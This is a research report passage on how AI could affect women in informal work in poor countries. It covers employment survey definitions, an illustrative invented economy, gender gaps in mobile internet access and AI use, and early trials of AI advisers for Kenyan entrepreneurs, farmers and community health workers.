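The Ghanaian districts were more commercial than the Malawian ones, so the figures can't be used to compare the two countries as a whole. The change over the season is more informative. In Malawi, women were almost twice as likely to count as employed farmers at the end of the season as at the start. Some had moved to other crops or animals, and others may have had a clearer idea of what they would sell. Among Malawians who farmed in both rounds, half gave a different answer the second time.

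When a survey stops counting a farmer as employed, the number of employed people falls but the number of exposed workers doesn't, because farmers are not exposed. The exposed share rises although nobody's work has changed. Gaddis and colleagues add that many own-use farmers still count as employed because they also do other work for money. If a woman's other work is selling at a market stall, the survey now records her as a trader, which raises the share again.

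Some countries narrowed their count of employed women long before 2013. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), India's national sample survey did not count women as employed if they combined housework with sewing, weaving or collecting firewood, on the grounds that such work was negligible. National accounting rules treat the same activities as economic. Exposure estimates that pool countries may therefore mix several definitions of women's employment.

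### What a market seller does

The exposure score depends on a task list. ISCO-08 briefly lists the tasks of stall and market salespersons: getting permission for a pitch, choosing stock and setting prices, buying supplies, putting up the stall, selling and taking payment, and keeping accounts and stock records. This list fits a trader in Accra fairly well, since it includes finding supplies and setting prices.

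Anthropologists who have watched traders at work describe much the same tasks with a different emphasis. In a 1978 article on a Moroccan bazaar, Clifford Geertz argued that the hard part of trading is finding out what goods are worth, and that people do this by bargaining at length and returning to the same partners. Gracia Clark's 1994 book on the market women of Kumasi, Ghana, describes how they buy and sell on credit and fit their trade around cooking and childcare.

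| Part of the work | In the ISCO-08 outline? | Likely effect on her score if the list matched her day |
|---|---|---|
| Finding suppliers and buying stock | Yes | None |
| Bargaining | Only within pricing and selling | Unclear: AI can report prices, but she does the talking |
| Deciding whom to trust with credit | No | Lower |
| Answering customers and chasing debts by phone | No | Higher |
| Keeping accounts and stock records | Yes | Lower, if she keeps none |
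| Minding children at the stall | No, because it is not paid work | None |

AI could affect bargaining more than a task score reflects. If a trader can ask her phone what cloth sold for that morning in another town, she bargains from a stronger position, provided someone has reported the price. But her customers can ask too, and the advantage may then go to them.

Occupational lists leave out caring for one's own children, which limits what a trader can do with AI. A woman with a toddler on her lap can speak to a phone more easily than she can type on it. Unpaid work also takes up much of her day. In Sri Lanka, Discenza and colleagues found that employed women spent more than half of their working time on unpaid services for their own households, while employed men spent three quarters of theirs on paid work. A trader who saves half an hour on sums by using an AI assistant may well spend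 that time on housework such as cooking.

Small changes to the task list could reclassify her. Her mean score of 0.35 and spread of 0.17 add up to 0.52, just over the 0.5 line. Suppose the official list had eight tasks with that mean and spread. Adding two tasks that AI could do little of, such as judging a borrower and keeping up ties with a supplier, each scored 0.2, would lower the mean to 0.32 and the spread to 0.16. The sum would be 0.48, and she would no longer count as exposed. Adding a single task for phone messages instead, scored 0.7, would raise the sum to 0.58.

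These scores are guesses. Hurulle and Ekanayake recommend small studies that record what people in a particular occupation do and compare it with the standard task lists. For market traders, such a study should also record how long each task takes.

### An invented economy

To compare the size of these errors, suppose that a labour force survey in a poor country counts everyone who farms as employed, as the 1982 standards did, and finds 1,000 employed women.

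| Main job | Women | Exposed on the ILO–NASK index? |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, including help on a family farm | 560 | No |
| Selling at a market stall | 100 | Yes |
| Cleaning or cooking in other people's homes | 90 | No |
| Selling food in the street | 80 | No |
| Sewing | 70 | No |
| Keeping or serving in a shop | 30 | Yes |
| Clerical work | 10 | Yes |
| Other jobs | 60 | No (assumed) |

The exposed women are the 100 stall traders, 30 shop workers and 10 clerks, so the exposed share is 140 out of 1,000, or 14 per cent. That is close to the published estimates for low-income countries. Now suppose three more facts about this economy:

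- The survey missed 200 women who help on family farms, which would make the true number of employed women a fifth higher, about the size of the gap in Sri Lanka.
- Of the women in the survey, 90 farmers and 20 dressmakers also sell at a market stall as a second job.
- Half of the 560 farmers grow food mainly for their own families, and 40 of these are among the farmers who also sell at a stall.

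The table changes one thing at a time and states what each result implies about the original 14 per cent.

| Change | Exposed women | Women counted | Exposed share | Implication for the 14 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 1,000 | 14.0% | |
| Stall traders fall just below the threshold | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0% | Too high |
| Add the 200 missing farm helpers | 140 | 1,200 | 11.7% | Too high |
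| Add 200 missing women, but 50 of them are stall traders | 190 | 1,200 | 15.8% | Too low |
| Count every woman who has an exposed job, main or second | 250 | 1,000 | 25.0% | Too low |
| Apply the 2013 definition, ignoring second jobs | 140 | 720 | 19.4% | Neither: only the definition changed |
| Apply the 2013 definition and record the 40 as traders | 180 | 760 | 23.7% | Too low for these 40; otherwise only the definition changed |

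The estimate depends most on the traders' exposure score and on whether second jobs are counted. Moving traders below the exposure threshold cuts it by 10 percentage points and counting second jobs raises it by 11, while counting a fifth more women as working lowers it by just over two. But second jobs raise the estimate only if traders are above the threshold, because all the second jobs in this economy are at market stalls. If traders were below it, the share would stay at 4 per cent even with second jobs counted.

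Counting every woman with an exposed second job also overstates how much of the women's work AI could affect. If all the women work the same total hours, and those with a second job spend a quarter of their hours on it, exposed jobs account for about 17 per cent of hours, not 25.

Coarse codes could move the estimate in either direction. Suppose the survey recorded the 210 women who sell things only as sales workers. If a researcher borrowed the mix of sales jobs from a country where 80 per cent of such women worked in shops or at stalls, 168 of the 210 would count as exposed and the national share would be 17.8 per cent. If only half did in that country, the count would be 105 and the share 11.5 per cent.

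The 2013 definition can create a gap in measured exposure between women and men who have the same main jobs. Suppose that 1,000 men in this economy had the same main jobs as the women, and that nobody who farmed for the family had other paid work. If they answered as Malawian farmers did at the end of the season, 58 per cent of the male farmers and 41 per cent of the female farmers would still count as employed. The exposed share would then be 18.3 per cent for men and 20.9 per cent for women. With answers from the start of the season, it would be 25.1 per cent for men and 24.9 per cent for women.

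## Does poor internet access protect women or keep them from the benefits?

Exposure scores don't account for whether a worker can get online. A cloth trader with no phone has the same score as one with a smartphone and a good signal, although only the second could use an AI assistant. Being offline might protect the first trader from AI, or it might only keep her from benefiting from it. To investigate this, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler divided the exposed jobs in 49 countries by whether the workers have internet access.

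### How the researchers split the jobs

The data on internet access came from three groups of surveys: Latin American household surveys, household surveys from the West African monetary union, and PIAAC. The researchers give the number of countries with such data as 32, although their list has 31, perhaps because Chile is in two of the groups. In the other 18 countries, which include India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, they had no data on access and predicted it with a logistic regression:

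ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

p is the probability that a worker has internet access. The xs are her sex, age group, education, broad occupation and industry, combinations of these, and national figures such as income per head, access to electricity and the share of people online. The researchers estimated the βs from the countries with data and applied them to the others. If a shop assistant in Bangladesh has a p of 0.3, she counts as 0.3 of a connected exposed worker and 0.7 of an unconnected exposed worker.

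The model classified 83 per cent of people correctly where it could be checked. But many of those people live in rich countries where almost everyone is online, so a model that called all of them connected would nearly always be right. There is much less evidence from poor countries. Only four low-income countries (Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Togo) have measured data on internet access, and no country in South Asia does.

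### Which exposed workers are offline?

Across the 49 countries, 441.8 million jobs are in gradients 1 and 2, where AI is more likely to assist workers than to replace them. Workers in 66.9 million of these jobs (15.1 per cent) have no internet access. That average includes the United States and much of Europe, so the share in the poorest countries is far higher. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler think the total is too low, because many low-income countries lack good data.

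In Mali, about 12 per cent of jobs are exposed to AI, and about 10 per cent of the people in those jobs have internet access. So about 1.2 per cent of workers have both an exposed job and a connection (0.12 × 0.10). In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have both.

A second figure for Mali in the same paper is harder to interpret. In the richest households, 26 per cent of workers have jobs that AI could assist, and "only 22 percent" have internet access. If that means 22 per cent of the 26 per cent, workers in the richest fifth of households with both an exposed job and a connection would make up about 1.1 per cent of Mali's workers. This fits the national figure of 1.2 per cent, and nearly all Malians with both would then live in the richest fifth. If it means 22 per cent of all workers in the richest fifth, they would make up about 4.4 per cent of Mali's workers, more than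 three times the national figure. That reading could be right only if the 10 per cent were also a share of all workers, in which case most exposed Malians would be online and the 1.2 per cent would be wrong.

The figures for Guinea-Bissau make the low estimate for Mali more believable. Shop assistants are only slightly less common in Guinea-Bissau than in Poland, so on exposure alone the two countries look similar. But nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with only 4.3 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. Shop assistants with internet access therefore make up almost 7 per cent of all workers in Poland and about 0.2 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. The gap is similar for car, taxi and van drivers, who are mostly men, with all of them having access in Poland and 7.8 per cent in Guinea-Bissau.

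Office workers in poor countries have much better internet access. In low-income countries, 13.2 per cent of college graduates have jobs in gradients 3 and 4, where AI might take over most of the work, and 72 per cent of those graduates have internet access. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler call this pattern "no buffer, big bottlenecks". The ILO concludes that disruption may reach developing countries before the productivity gains do.

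A worker's own internet access matters less for whether AI displaces her than for whether she benefits from it. An employer who automates a payroll clerk's work uses the firm's connection, so the clerk is no safer if she has no internet at home. An own-account trader has no firm to connect her, so she cannot use an AI assistant without her own phone and data.

Being offline protects very few women from losing work to AI. In low-income countries, few women have jobs that AI might take over, and most people in such jobs are online. Far more women work in small trade, but AI could take over little of that work. A trader who is offline misses out on AI's help with messages and sums, and she can still lose customers to a rival who is online.

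### When a household's connection counts as hers

The estimates are less reliable for women because the Latin American and West African surveys recorded one answer about digital devices for the whole household, while PIAAC asked each person about their own use. If a husband has a smartphone, his wife counts as connected even if she has no phone and he takes his to work.

Suppose interviewers survey 1,000 married couples. Both spouses have a phone with internet in 200 of them, only the husband has one in 150, and only the wife has one in 50. If the interviewers asked only whether the household had internet, they would count 40 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men as connected. If they asked each person separately, they would count 25 per cent of the women and 35 per cent of the men.

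A question about household access gives husband and wife the same answer, so it can show a gap between women and men only through people who live in other kinds of household. This also affects the 18 countries with predicted access. The model includes each worker's sex, but in poorer countries the researchers could estimate its effect only from household answers. Their predictions for India and Pakistan therefore probably understate the gap between women's and men's access.

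Women who share a phone still get some use from it. Daniel reports in *Women still behind men in mobile access and digital payments* that, according to the World Bank, many women rely on shared devices. The cloth trader could do her accounts on her husband's phone in the evening, though he would then see what she had earned. She could not use it to answer customers during the day.

### Women's phones and mobile internet

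More direct figures come from *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) by the GSMA, the association of mobile network operators. The report is based on a face-to-face survey of more than 16,000 people in 14 low- and middle-income countries, and its regional estimates are modelled. The gaps in the table are relative, so a gap of 25 per cent means that women are a quarter less likely than men to use mobile internet. The figures for men are calculated from the women's share and the gap.

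| Region | Women who own a phone, 2025 | Women using mobile internet, 2017 | Women using mobile internet, 2025 | Men using mobile internet, 2025 | Gap in use, 2017 | Gap in use, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 72% | 23% | 35% | about 47% | 36% | 26% |
| South Asia | 76% | 17% | 51% | about 68% | 66% | 25% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 81% | 40% | 56% | about 66% | 22% | 15% |
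| Latin America and the Caribbean | 85% | 57% | 77% | about 78% | 6% | 1% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 92% | 61% | 79% | about 81% | 6% | 3% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 94% | 61% | 87% | about 91% | 7% | 4% |
| All low- and middle-income countries | 84% | 42% | 65% | about 74% | 25% | 12% |

The household measure matters least in Latin America, where women are about as likely as men to be online. It matters most in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, which have the largest gaps between women and men in internet use and much of the world's informal work. South Asia has changed fastest, and women there are three times as likely to use mobile internet as in 2017. In Pakistan the gap in use has fallen to 8 per cent, with 53 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men online, according to Profit's *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (2026). Pakistan's gap in phone ownership is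 still large, so some of these women may be using someone else's phone.

In sub-Saharan Africa the share of women online rose from 23 to 35 per cent, but the number of women offline also rose, from 211 million to 226 million, because the population grew. According to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), the gap in internet use between women and men tends to be two to three times wider in rural areas than in urban ones. A woman who trades in a village market is therefore less likely to be online than the average woman in the region.

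Using AI for business also requires a suitable phone. In low- and middle-income countries, women are 13 per cent less likely than men to own a smartphone, according to the GSMA. The World Bank's Global Findex survey found that only 33 per cent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa and 40 per cent in South Asia own one. The South Asian figure is hard to reconcile with the table, which implies that about 60 per cent of adults there use mobile internet. Shared phones and different survey years may explain part of the difference, but either estimate could be quite inaccurate.

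Income matters more than sex for owning a smartphone, according to the World Bank (2025). In Sri Lanka, for example, Daniel reports that 70 per cent of women and 80 per cent of men have access to a mobile phone, but 43 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men use a smartphone. Low income may well keep poor traders in Colombo offline whether they are women or men.

The West African figures hide the gap between women and men, and they may also understate how many traders can get online. Only 4.3 per cent of shop assistants in Guinea-Bissau count as connected, while the GSMA estimates that 35 per cent of women across the region use mobile internet. Some of the difference is real, because Guinea-Bissau is a very poor country and its survey dates from 2021. But a woman asked about her household's internet access may think of a fixed connection at home and answer no, even if she buys data for her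 phone.

### Who uses AI?

Far fewer people use AI than have internet access. In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population used it, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which draws on the company's own usage data. The share was 27.5 per cent in the Global North and 15.4 per cent in the Global South, which includes countries much richer than those where most women work informally. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* puts use below 10 per cent in some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia.

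Evidence on women in lower-income countries comes mainly from India and Kenya. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) infers users' sex from their first names. A little over 40 per cent of Indian users had typically feminine names, a share that had risen over the previous year. Worldwide, people with such names send just over half of all messages. The first figure counts users and the second counts messages, so they are not strictly comparable, and names are a rough guide to sex. But they suggest that India still has a gender gap in use that has closed elsewhere. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in the United States, men and women were equally likely to use chatbots.

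Researchers in the Kenyan study offered more than 17,000 adults help with getting access to ChatGPT, and women were still 13.1 per cent less likely than men to take it up, according to eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*. Such a gap would compound the gap in internet access. Women in sub-Saharan Africa are 26 per cent less likely than men to use mobile internet. If those who are online were also 13 per cent less likely than men online to use AI, women as a whole would be about 36 per cent less likely than men to use it (1 − 0.74 × 0.87). This is only an illustration, because the Kenyan figure may already reflect some differences in phone access.

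Surveys of businesswomen give a much more positive picture. Malik, Naz and colleagues (2026), in *Adopted, not embedded*, surveyed 3,072 women in low- and middle-income countries who owned at least 51 per cent of a business, and 82 per cent used AI in that business. The women answered a 42-question online form that they had found mostly through partner organisations and social media. A trader who has no phone or cannot read could not have taken part. The researchers acknowledge that their respondents are better educated and better connected than other women entrepreneurs.

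The survey is more useful on how connected women use AI. Among frequent users, 66 per cent used it for marketing, 40 per cent for bookkeeping and finance, and 33 per cent for operations. The researchers suggest that women first try AI on tasks where a mistake would do little harm. If the cloth trader behaves like these women, she is more likely to use an assistant for her messages than for her accounts. These figures don't show whether such use would raise her earnings.

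This kind of selection is difficult to correct for. In *Generative AI Adoption Tracker*, Garimella (2026) combined an online panel in India with about 600 people from rural areas, for a total of 1,795, and reweighted the answers by age, sex and place of residence. Garimella still treats the estimates as upper bounds because people who answer online surveys are more likely to use AI.

### How concentrated is AI use in professional work?

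The most detailed evidence on the kinds of work people do with AI comes from the International Monetary Fund. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used samples of a million conversations each with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET and estimates how many hours AI saves on it. Fan and Nguyen added up these hours for nine broad occupational groups in each country and calculated an index of how far the savings go to the best-paid groups:

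ACI = (2 ÷ μ) × Σ gₛeₛ(Rₛ − ½)

For each group s, gₛ is its share of the hours saved, eₛ is its share of employment, and Rₛ is its position in the country's wage ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The term μ is the sum of gₛeₛ over all groups. The index is positive when the savings go mostly to well-paid groups and negative when they go mostly to low-paid ones.

Suppose professionals are the best-paid group in a country, make up 5 per cent of its workers and receive all the savings. Their position is 0.975, the midpoint of the top 5 per cent, and μ is 0.05. The index is then (2 ÷ 0.05) × 0.05 × (0.975 − 0.5), or 0.95. If they made up 20 per cent of workers, the index would be 0.80.

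Fan and Nguyen put the index for February 2026 at 0.98 in Tanzania, 0.84 in India, 0.78 in Kenya and 0.49 in the United States. Professionals make up fewer than 5 per cent of Tanzanian workers, so almost all the measured value of AI there is in work that few people do. Fan and Nguyen also value the time saved at only about 0.1 per cent of GDP in low-income countries, compared with 4.2 per cent in high-income ones.

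These results fit the evidence on phones, but they cannot show how many market women use AI. Anthropic classifies each conversation by its task, without knowing the user's job. If the cloth trader asks Claude to work out her profit, the conversation will probably count as bookkeeping or accounting, not market selling. Helping students with coursework is a common task that counts as teaching, so a schoolgirl's homework question could add to the professionals' share.

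To protect users' privacy, Anthropic also withholds any task with only a few conversations in a country. In February 2026, 29.4 per cent of conversations in the countries studied had no usable task at national level, mostly for this reason. The rule removes unusual uses in countries with few Claude users. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for three periods, every remaining conversation fell into a single occupational group. Claude use in the poorest countries therefore looks more concentrated by occupation than it is.

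Some omissions work the other way. The data leave out traffic from companies that connect their own software to Claude, about half of which is programming and mathematical work. Fan and Nguyen think that including it would raise the index. The data also leave out ChatGPT and other rivals, and Claude's users have historically included unusually many software engineers. The researchers do not separate women from men, so any conclusion about women has to come from the jobs women hold. Little of the measured use is in the jobs that most women in informal work do.

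The concentration is starting to ease. Between August and November 2025 the index fell in 32 of 108 countries, and in the following three months it fell in 53 of 110, as people used Claude more for education, sales and office work.

### Language, literacy and cost

An AI assistant that handles a woman's language badly is of little use to her even if she is online. Microsoft reports that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little text for training models. Better models seem to help, as Microsoft attributes part of the growth in AI use in Asia in early 2026 to improvements in how models handle Asian languages. But the countries where use grew most were South Korea, Thailand and Japan, which are not poor.

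Fan and Nguyen found that AI use is spreading beyond professional work faster in countries where English is an official language. They attribute this to local knowledge, since models learn more from a country's laws, school curricula and business documents when these are in English. The effect is very small, lowering the index by an extra 0.004 to 0.006 every three months. At the lower rate, an extra drop of 0.1 would take about six years. Traders also don't necessarily work in the official language. English is Ghana's official language, but a woman who bargains in Twi may still need an assistant that understands Twi.

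People without mobile internet most often say the cost of a handset is what stops them, followed by literacy and digital skills, according to the GSMA. The World Bank found a similar pattern in Arab countries, where half of the adults without a smartphone said they could not afford one, and difficulty with reading and typing came second. Women who are already online are mainly concerned about safety and the price of data. Malik and colleagues cite estimates that households in lower-income countries spend nearly 9 per cent of their budgets on communication services, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in richer ones. They also cite a World Bank estimate that fewer than 15 per cent of adults in low- and middle-income countries have intermediate digital skills, such as using a spreadsheet.

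### Could voice assistants narrow the gap?

Speaking to an assistant removes the need to read and type. Malik and colleagues recommend tools that turn speech and photographs into business records and run on cheap smartphones with poor connections. A trader could then say what she had sold, and the tool would write up her accounts.

There is little direct evidence that voice tools bring in women who would otherwise not use AI. According to OpenAI, Indian users are above the global median in their use of every ChatGPT tool it measured except Voice Mode, the spoken version of ChatGPT. This finding is weak evidence about women who cannot read, because about 80 per cent of messages in India come from people aged 18 to 34, most of whom can type. But it does show that a voice feature may not be heavily used even in a country with many languages and many people who read poorly. A proper test would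 offer spoken and typed versions of the same assistant to randomly chosen women and men, and compare how many were still using each after several months.

How much voice assistants could help depends largely on the phone they need. An assistant inside a smartphone app helps a woman who has a smartphone but struggles to type. One that answered ordinary phone calls would also work on a basic handset. In sub-Saharan Africa 72 per cent of women own a phone but only 35 per cent use mobile internet, so a call-based service could in principle reach twice as many of them. The gap between women and men would also be narrower, because it is 10 per cent in phone ownership and 26 per cent in mobile internet use. In South Asia the gap would fall from 25 to 15 per cent. These are upper limits, because a trader would still have to pay for the call, make herself understood in a noisy market and trust the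 answer.

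## What have surveys and trials found when informal workers use AI?

Exposure scores and internet access show who could use AI, but not whether using it raises their income. Researchers can test this with a randomised trial, offering a tool to a randomly chosen group and comparing their earnings with those of participants who weren't offered it. Published earnings results seem to exist for only one such trial of generative AI with small businesses in a lower-income economy, which took place in Kenya. It found no clear effect on average, but businesses that were already doing well probably gained and the others lost.

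### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The researchers gave 322 of the owners free, unlimited use of a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 received business guides written by the ILO, which served as a placebo because owners rarely use such guides.

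The researchers instructed the adviser to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions suited to a small Kenyan business. For example, it would tell an owner looking for capital to try her family or a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than venture capital. Of the 322 owners, 275 used it at least once. They asked about crop pests, lost stock and customers who had stopped coming. A coffee vendor who sold on foot had too many customers who owed money and asked how to refuse credit politely.

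Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, and 97 per cent answered every survey. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, measured in standard deviations. They had said in advance that they would compare businesses that started above the median with those that started below it.

| Businesses | Effect of the adviser (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
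|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| Below the median at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% lower |
| Above the median at the start | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% higher |

The average effect for all businesses is close to zero because the gains and losses nearly cancel out. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 per cent and the gain at over 15 per cent.

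There is better evidence that the adviser hurt weaker businesses than that it helped stronger ones. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if the adviser had no effect) was 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger ones. The difference between the two groups is also less clear on a log-like scale, which magnifies differences among businesses that earn almost nothing. Otis and colleagues argue that this scale is unsuitable for their data, but some of the poorest informal businesses fall in the range it magnifies.

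The stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Among weaker owners without the AI adviser, 39 per cent mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The share was 11.8 percentage points higher among those with the adviser, though the interval runs from 0.9 to 22.8. The stronger owners more often made changes that fitted their own business. One internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and another owner found a way to keep the power on during blackouts.

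A discount can harm a trader's business. Suppose the cloth trader in Accra buys a length of cloth for 80 cedis and sells it for 100, making 20 cedis on each. If she cuts the price by 10 per cent, she makes only 10 cedis and has to sell twice as many lengths to earn the same. A discount might still be right if she has old stock to clear, but she has to know whether that is her situation.

This is the reverse of the result for customer-service agents, among whom the least skilled gained most. The agents used AI for one narrow task, replying to customers, and the software suggested the replies. The Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which of about two dozen suggestions to follow.

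### How well does the trial represent women traders?

Women made up about a third of the sample, according to Otis and colleagues' appendix. The effect did not differ significantly between men and everyone else (p = 0.24), but the test was weak because only about 205 of the 640 owners were not men. The confidence interval for the whole sample extends about 0.11 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the interval for 205 people would extend about 0.19. An effect on women as large as the stronger businesses' gain could easily have gone undetected.

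The owners also differed from most women in informal work. The median owner was 26, had run the business for a year and held a college degree, and all of them had responded to a Facebook advertisement. Their monthly profits were modest, mostly between about $15 and $340, and about a fifth sold clothing. Many of the businesses were probably informal, but the sample probably included few older market women with little schooling.

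How much the owners already knew about AI is unclear. The researchers' article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80 per cent had never used a generative AI tool, but their appendix shows 36 per cent using ChatGPT at least once a week, so at least one figure must be wrong. The trial found no sign that the effect depended on earlier use.

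Today's models are much better than the GPT-4 of 2023, so a newer adviser might give fewer generic answers. But the weaker owners struggled to choose among suggestions, and a better model solves that only if it learns enough about the business to choose for them. Columbia Business School quotes David Holtz, one of the researchers, as saying that human coaches may help fill the gap. Holtz estimates that the adviser itself costs only a few dollars per person, so even a modest average gain would make it worthwhile.

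### Trials under way with other small businesses

Several newer trials come closer to women's informal work, but so far they have published only their designs. The largest, in Tanzania, is registered as *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026). It compares a spoken AI assistant, a spoken training course, both together and neither, which should show whether AI adds anything to ordinary training. IPA, a research organisation that runs trials on poverty, describes the study as covering 1,200 business owners, with an emphasis on women's understanding of loans.

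*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) is an ongoing trial in Kampala of an AI mentor that helps business owners understand their customers and attract more of them. Another trial, *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, offers half its participants a course in using AI and measures revenue and profit.

J-PAL's *AI Saathi*, a planned pilot in Pakistan, is for women who run tiny businesses. Its assistant requires no reading and offers business advice, emotional support or both to clients of a microfinance programme. The pilot will divide 200 clients into four groups of 50. When two groups of that size are compared, the confidence interval extends about 0.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate, before any adjustment for earlier earnings. The largest effect in the Kenyan trial was half that, so the pilot can test whether women use the assistant but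 probably can't show whether it raises profits.

Some organisations report gains without using a comparison group. MAIA's *AI business coaching* describes a WhatsApp coach that has reached 13,600 entrepreneurs, mainly in Peru, Panama and Colombia, which are richer than the countries this report mostly covers. In an evaluation of 102 Colombian coffee farmers, the share with a registered business rose from 2 to 17 per cent, but some might have registered anyway, for instance because a buyer asked them to. The average sales gain of about $11 a month comes from 239 users who answered a survey in the chat, and people who had stopped using the coach were unlikely to answer it.

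### Farmers

The ILO's index counts farming as not exposed. AI cannot weed a field, but organisations have built many AI tools that answer questions about sick plants.

The largest surveys of farmers who use these tools come from 60 Decibels, a company that interviews the customers of social enterprises. Its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) covers 450 Kenyan farmers who use FarmerChat, an AI adviser that answers typed, spoken and photographed questions. Most were new to digital advice and trusted what FarmerChat told them, and the company reports that women had positive experiences. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes a related study of more than 800 smallholders, 38 per cent of them women. Women were more willing than men to recommend the services. A third of the farmers found the information hard to understand, and those with less schooling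 found it harder.

Surveys of users leave out everyone who never started or soon stopped. Suppose an organisation offers an AI adviser to 1,000 farmers, 200 keep using it, and 160 of those say that it helps. A survey of users would report that 80 per cent find it helpful, but those 160 are only 16 per cent of the farmers offered it. The women who answer may also be unusual, because women in rural Africa are much less likely than men to be online.

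Even satisfied users can't easily judge how much advice has helped them. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) reports a survey of 36 Ghanaian farmers who used an AI tool to diagnose crop problems. The vast majority estimated that it had saved most of their harvest, and the paper treats this as proof that the tool directly benefited their livelihoods. But a farmer who sprays her maize and gets a good crop cannot know what would have happened without the advice. The farmers' opinions of the tool are better evidence than their harvest estimates. They trusted its advice more when they knew that an agricultural officer had checked it, and they asked to be able to speak their questions and use local languages such as Twi.

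*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* is the registration of a trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages, which runs until March 2027 and should measure effects on farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and income. The trial randomises villages rather than individuals, which helps because a farmer who gets good advice is likely to pass it on to her neighbours. A smaller study, *Digital Advisory Channels for Women Farmers in Malawi* (2026), focuses on women.

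### Community health workers

Community health workers visit households, give basic care and refer people to clinics. Ng'weno and Dahouei count about 637,000 paid workers in sub-Saharan Africa and 3.7 million volunteers. AI tools for them are increasing faster than the evidence on those tools. Miller (2025, updated April 2026) lists 38 programmes that use AI with community health workers in low- and middle-income countries, 22 of which use language models or other generative AI. No randomised trial had tested any of the 22, and for 15 of them the only evidence was reports from organisations.

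The published research mostly measures the quality of answers. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos on 15 common questions from women about topics such as pregnancy and family planning. Each person answered first with their usual resources and then with ChatGPT-3.5, an early free version. Four clinicians who did not know which answers were which rated the ChatGPT-assisted ones higher on every measure, including accuracy, safety and completeness. The community health extension workers improved most.

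Everyone answered the questions without AI first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt. Several of the researchers also work for mDoc, a company that provides AI-supported health coaching. The study involved no patients, so it can't show whether anyone's health improved.

Health workers rated whether they sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT on a five-point scale, where 1 means strong disagreement with the statement. The typical community health extension worker answered 1, and the typical doctor or nurse answered 2.5. The people with the least training gained most from the tool but questioned it least, which is a problem if its answers are wrong.

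*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025) studied a WhatsApp chatbot in India for ASHAs, women who work as community health volunteers and are paid per task. The chatbot passes questions it can't answer to human experts. Interviews and message logs showed that the women used it to privately ask questions they hesitated to ask their supervisors, but the supervisors worried about the extra work of answering.

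A trial in two Nigerian states may show whether such tools can work without the internet. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a free phone line that 100 community health extension workers can call from a basic phone to ask an AI about diagnosis and treatment. Medical experts read the transcripts and call the health worker if the advice was unsafe.

None of these studies measures the health workers' earnings. If an AI assistant lets an ASHA finish more tasks, she may earn more, because she is paid for each one. A volunteer without such payments may see more patients and still earn nothing, even if AI improves her work and her patients benefit.

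### What do informal workers ask AI, and what do they expect?

There seems to be no nationally representative survey of how informal workers use AI or what they fear or expect from it. The closest evidence on how very poor people use it comes from GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. In rural Rwanda, it offered a WhatsApp chatbot to 832 people who were receiving about $1,000 each, with no limit on what they could ask. They sent 21,000 messages between November 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 25 per person with access.

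GiveDirectly had expected people to ask the chatbot about the cash and about business. They asked about those and about market prices, but also wrote about quarrels with a spouse and a child who coughed at night. They used the chatbot more in the late evening, after the farm work was done and the children were asleep. It handled their language, Kinyarwanda, unevenly, its voice function was slow and unreliable, and it had much less information about villages than about the capital.

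The pilot is more informative than a survey of app users because GiveDirectly chose who was offered the tool, and because messages record what people asked, rather than what they say they use AI for. But the pilot had no comparison group and did not measure income. GiveDirectly plans to compare cash alone with cash plus a chatbot.

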